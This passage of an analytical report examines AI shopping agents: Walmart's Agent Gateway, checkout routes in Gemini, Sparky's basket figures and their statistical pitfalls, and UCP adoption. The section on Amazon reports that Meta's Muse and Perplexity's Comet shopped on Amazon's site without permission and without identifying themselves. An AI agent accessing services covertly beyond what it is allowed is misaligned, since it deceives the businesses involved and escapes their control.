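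If an agent places an order the shopper did not want, the shopper can use Walmart's returns process. This policy is more favorable to shoppers than Target's March terms, which made customers responsible for orders their agents place. The shopper still has to notice the mistake and send the item back.

Walmart also promised to limit what agents learn about customers. It would help an agent find a customer's usual sourdough without sharing the customer's wider shopping history. The agent would still learn that the customer usually buys sourdough, and after a few months of ordering groceries, it would have reconstructed much of that history from its own orders.

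Walmart said that agents will see the same prices as people, and added, "We price products, not people." If Walmart keeps to this, an agent could not get a customer a higher price by revealing that the customer was in a hurry. The fear that agents could do this was behind the January dispute over Gemini.

### What was live by December, and where Gemini fits in

The gateway began as an invitation-only beta for companies and developers. Muse was connected by 25 November, when AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) described people using it to find and compare Walmart products and look for deals. Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping* also described Muse shopping as available.

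Walmart had promised Agent Profiles "in the next month", meaning by about 21 November. Whether they arrived on time is unconfirmed. Under Walmart's design, an agent gets a profile when it first shops through the gateway, so Muse should have needed one to place any order that way, but might not have needed one to search for deals.

Gemini's position is less clear. KSL's report, from Reuters, names Gemini, ChatGPT and Muse as assistants that the gateway allows to connect, but it does not show that Google had connected Gemini. By Rijo's reading, Walmart's post also lists "conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others" among the places where it already sells. This is better evidence that some kind of Walmart shopping was running in Gemini by October, six months after the date Walmart's Daniel Danker had given for Sparky to arrive there.

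The post doesn't specify what kind of shopping it was. Danker's description of the plan suggests it involved Sparky, since he spoke of Gemini working as a partner to "our AI agent", according to Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. He also said it was "very early days" for such integrations. There are now at least three ways a Gemini user might buy from Walmart without leaving Gemini.

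| Route | Who places the order | Where the card details are | Evidence that it worked for Walmart in Gemini by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own checkout | The shopper, on Google's screen | Google Pay | Conflicting: PPC Land reports that Walmart switched it on on 11 January, but Google still listed Walmart as "coming soon" on 11 February. Google later named Walmart as a retailer in the Universal Cart |
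| Sparky inside Gemini | The shopper, on Walmart's screen | Walmart account | Walmart lists Gemini as an integration, without details |
| Agent Gateway | The agent, with approval or within a limit | Walmart account | None, though Muse was connected |

Like Sparky, the gateway shifts control toward Walmart. In Google's checkout, the shopper gives permission by tapping "Pay with GPay", and Google passes it on. With the gateway, the shopper gives permission to Walmart, which stores the limits and can withdraw an agent's access. Walmart could still use Google's standard, UCP, because it can run over MCP, as PPC Land explains. It isn't clear whether the gateway uses UCP's message formats.

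David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, thought the controls would give people confidence in a way of shopping he still called "experimental".

### Amazon and Home Depot

Amazon blocked Muse in September. Customers who tried to use it saw a notice that unauthorized AI agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon said that Meta had no permission to send Muse to its site and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Amazon had asked Meta to leave it out of the service, but Meta did not.

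Amazon had made a similar complaint about Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop for its user. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and stop using Comet covertly in Amazon's store. Amazon sued the next month, and in 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from accessing the site through Comet. The order is temporary, so it does not settle whether a shop can refuse an agent that a customer has chosen.

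Amazon's restrictions go beyond purchases. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon blocked the software ChatGPT uses to look up live information to answer questions, as well as the crawler behind OpenAI's search engine. OpenAI's economists had estimated that such software helps answer around 50 million shopping questions a day. Amazon was therefore willing to forgo being found through ChatGPT as well as sales made there. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was "having conversations" about working with outside agents.

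Analysts at EMARKETER think Amazon is also protecting its data on what people search for, its Prime members' loyalty and its advertising revenue. Walmart has its own versions of all three, so this doesn't fully explain why the two companies differ. Their market positions are a likelier explanation. Amazon is the largest online retailer in the US, and many shoppers go there directly, so an outside agent that compares shops could take sales from it, some of which Walmart might win.

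Home Depot accepts agents that identify themselves and the customer they are acting for. Angie Brown, its chief information officer, said the company was talking to Meta about how Muse should do that, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Knowing the customer would let Home Depot link an order to that person's account and see who authorized it.

Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon all want AI agents to identify themselves. Walmart has built a system for this, and Home Depot requires it for access. Amazon also requires agents to get its permission, which it has not given to Muse or Perplexity.

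### Sparky's larger baskets

Walmart reported its third-quarter results on 19 November. Its chief executive, John Furner, told analysts that US use of Sparky had more than doubled in a year and that customers who used it had 40% larger baskets, according to 格隆汇's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026). He said these customers were finding more of the items they wanted. Walmart had also recently launched Sparky in Mexico and Canada and at Sam's Club in the US.

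The trade press presented the comparison as cause and effect. Best (2026), in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*, wrote that using Sparky "has led to" the increase. Sparky may have caused part of it, but Walmart could have reported the same gap even if Sparky had no effect on anyone.

Suppose Walmart's online orders are either quick $50 orders or $150 weekly shops. Suppose also that Sparky never changes what people buy, but that they are more likely to open it when they have a long list.

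| Invented example | Quick orders ($50) | Weekly shops ($150) | Total for 100 orders | Average basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Sparky | 75 | 25 | $3,750 + $3,750 = $7,500 | $75 |
| With Sparky | 45 | 55 | $2,250 + $8,250 = $10,500 | $105 |

The average basket is 40% larger with Sparky, and the whole difference comes from which orders people used it for.

Sparky's newer features make this more likely. *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) reports that Sparky can now turn a shopping list, even a handwritten one, into a full cart, and can write a recipe and add the ingredients. The shoppers who try these features will be those with long lists. The features came around the end of the quarter, too late to explain much of the 40%, but they could widen the gap over the holidays.

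If the first users were unusually heavy shoppers, the gap should have shrunk as more ordinary customers joined them. Instead, it grew a little from the figure of about 35% that Walmart gave earlier in 2026, while use more than doubled. This fits the idea that Sparky itself adds something to baskets, but it could also fit a change in what people use Sparky for, such as more weekly shops and fewer single questions.

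Walmart could settle the matter by hiding Sparky from a randomly chosen group of customers for a month and comparing their spending with that of all other customers, including those who ignored Sparky. It may well have done so privately, since online retailers test much smaller changes this way.

Even if Sparky caused the whole 40%, its effect on sales would depend on the share of orders that involve it. *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Walmart's US online sales rose 23% in the quarter. If Sparky's share of orders had gone from 5% to 10%, a true 40% effect would have added about 2% to online sales. An increase from 20% to 40% would have added about 7%. Sparky's share doubles in both cases, so Furner's growth figure isn't enough to determine which is closer.

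Amazon similarly says that people who use its assistant, Rufus, are 60% more likely to buy, and that Rufus is on track to bring in more than $10 billion a year in extra sales. The 60% figure has the same weakness as Walmart's, and the $10 billion is extra only if those people would not have bought the same things without Rufus.

None of these figures is specific to Gemini. Sparky is mostly a tool for people already shopping with Walmart, and Furner's 40% figure does not separate out those who used it inside another company's assistant.

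### Arriving from an assistant and paying inside one

In December, PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that Walmart is finding that people who come to it through AI shopping agents are more inclined to buy, and that many have made up their minds by the time they arrive. Walmart does not appear to have released the underlying conversion rates itself, so the direction of the finding is more useful than any estimate of its size.

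The December finding compares people arriving from AI with people arriving by other routes, so it is consistent with the ChatGPT trial, in which products sold inside the chat converted at a third of the rate of click-outs. That trial compared two ways of paying among people who had all found a product in ChatGPT.

Both can be true at once, as these invented rates show.

| Where the shopper found the product | Where the shopper pays | Conversion rate |
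|---|---|---|
| A search engine or an advertisement | Walmart's site | 3% |
| An AI assistant | Walmart's site | 5% |
| An AI assistant | Inside the assistant | 1.7% |

Walmart found in December that the second rate was higher than the first, and it found in ChatGPT that the third was one-third of the second. These results suggest that assistants are good at sending Walmart people who are ready to buy, but that OpenAI's first checkout was a poor place for them to pay. The finding about ready buyers supports appearing in Gemini's answers, but not adding a buy button there.

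A high conversion rate among visitors also doesn't necessarily mean more sales. Suppose 100 people are curious about an air fryer. Without an assistant, all 100 visit Walmart's site and four buy one, a rate of 4%. With an assistant, 60 of them ask a few questions, decide they don't need one and never visit the site. The other 40 visit, and the same four buy. The conversion rate rises to 10%, but Walmart still sells four air fryers.

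Shoppers now browse in the assistant, where Walmart doesn't count those who only browse. Walmart gains only if the assistant sends it buyers who would otherwise have gone to another shop. In March, Danker claimed that ChatGPT brought Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. That claim is better evidence of a gain than the conversion rate.

### Thanksgiving traffic

The same caution applies to the holiday figures. Scott (2026), in *AI Shopping Traffic Converts 74% Better Than Traditional Browsing*, put online sales on Thanksgiving at a record $7.1 billion. That total is far too large to be one retailer's online sales for a day, although the headline names Walmart. By comparison, Adobe put all US online purchases on Black Friday 2025 at $11.8 billion.

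If 3% of ordinary visitors buy something, a rate 74% higher means that about 5.2% of visitors from AI do. The percentage doesn't show how many visitors came from AI. If one visitor in 100 did, those visitors would account for less than 2% of purchases even at the higher rate.

Figures like this also depend on visits to shops' websites. Someone who pays in Gemini never makes such a visit, so the purchase would normally be missing from both sides of the comparison. If the shoppers most set on buying switched to native checkout, the conversion rate of AI traffic could even fall, because they would no longer click through. The Thanksgiving figure therefore measures how well assistants work as a source of visitors, not how well their checkouts work.

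### How many shops have adopted UCP

Originality.ai, best known for detecting AI-written text, scanned more than 3 million websites for the public file that describes a shop's UCP system. By 21 May it had found the file on 26 sites, or about one in 115,000, PPC Land reported. None of those sites belonged to the companies that co-developed or endorsed the standard.

The scan missed some working sellers, since Etsy and Wayfair had been selling through Google's checkout for three months by then. PPC Land notes that merchants can take part in Google's version without hosting their own UCP endpoint. A scan of public files is therefore a poor way to count the shops in Gemini.

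The count is a better measure of UCP's other purpose, letting any assistant find a shop and buy from it without a private arrangement. In May, hardly any shops were ready for that. The count is also more than six months old, and Google has since released easier ways to connect, so the number in December could be much higher.

PPC Land also reports a test by Productrise, which followed more than 2 million listings from 9 to 31 August and matched identical products shown in AI Mode and in ordinary search on the same day. The products were 21.6% more expensive in AI Mode. The seller shown first was different in about half of the matches, so AI Mode probably favours different shops rather than charging people personal prices. Google's rule against charging more than on the shop's own site would not prevent this. The price gap gives shoppers a reason to check elsewhere before they press a buy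 button, which may reduce sales through the checkout.

### What people say they would do

EMARKETER reported that in a YouGov poll, apparently from August 2025, 42% of US adults said they were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. Much of that willingness depends on the guarantee, which neither Google nor Walmart offers. The question was also about letting software make the purchase. Some of the other 58% might be happy to take the smaller step of tapping "Pay with GPay" on an order they have just read.

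EMARKETER also cited a Salesforce survey in which 68% of shoppers worldwide were interested in agents that help with returns and exchanges. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, and shoppers can say they are interested in help with a tedious task without committing to use it. Neither survey measures willingness to pay inside an assistant such as Gemini. Worries about wrong information and ease of use were still putting people off.

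In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents, even though Google's checkout was free for the time being. Another of its reports found that only 15% had product data ready for agents to read, which would limit Gemini's checkout regardless of shopper demand.

### The missing figures for Gemini and AI Mode

Neither Google nor any retailer appears to have published order numbers, conversion rates or return rates for checkout in Gemini or AI Mode, even though Etsy and Wayfair had offered it for almost ten months by early December.

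Google and the retailer both see each order, so they have the sales data. A retailer may not want its competitors to learn what works, and Google may not want to publish small numbers for a new product. The lack of published figures is therefore weak evidence that sales are poor, although companies usually announce good sales.

Return rates would be especially useful. Shoppers who buy a rug after seeing one picture in a chat may be more likely to return it than those who have studied the shop's own page, but spending ten minutes telling Gemini about the room may make a return less likely. Wayfair could compare returns of the same rugs bought through Google's checkout and on its own site, though the two groups of shoppers might differ in other ways.
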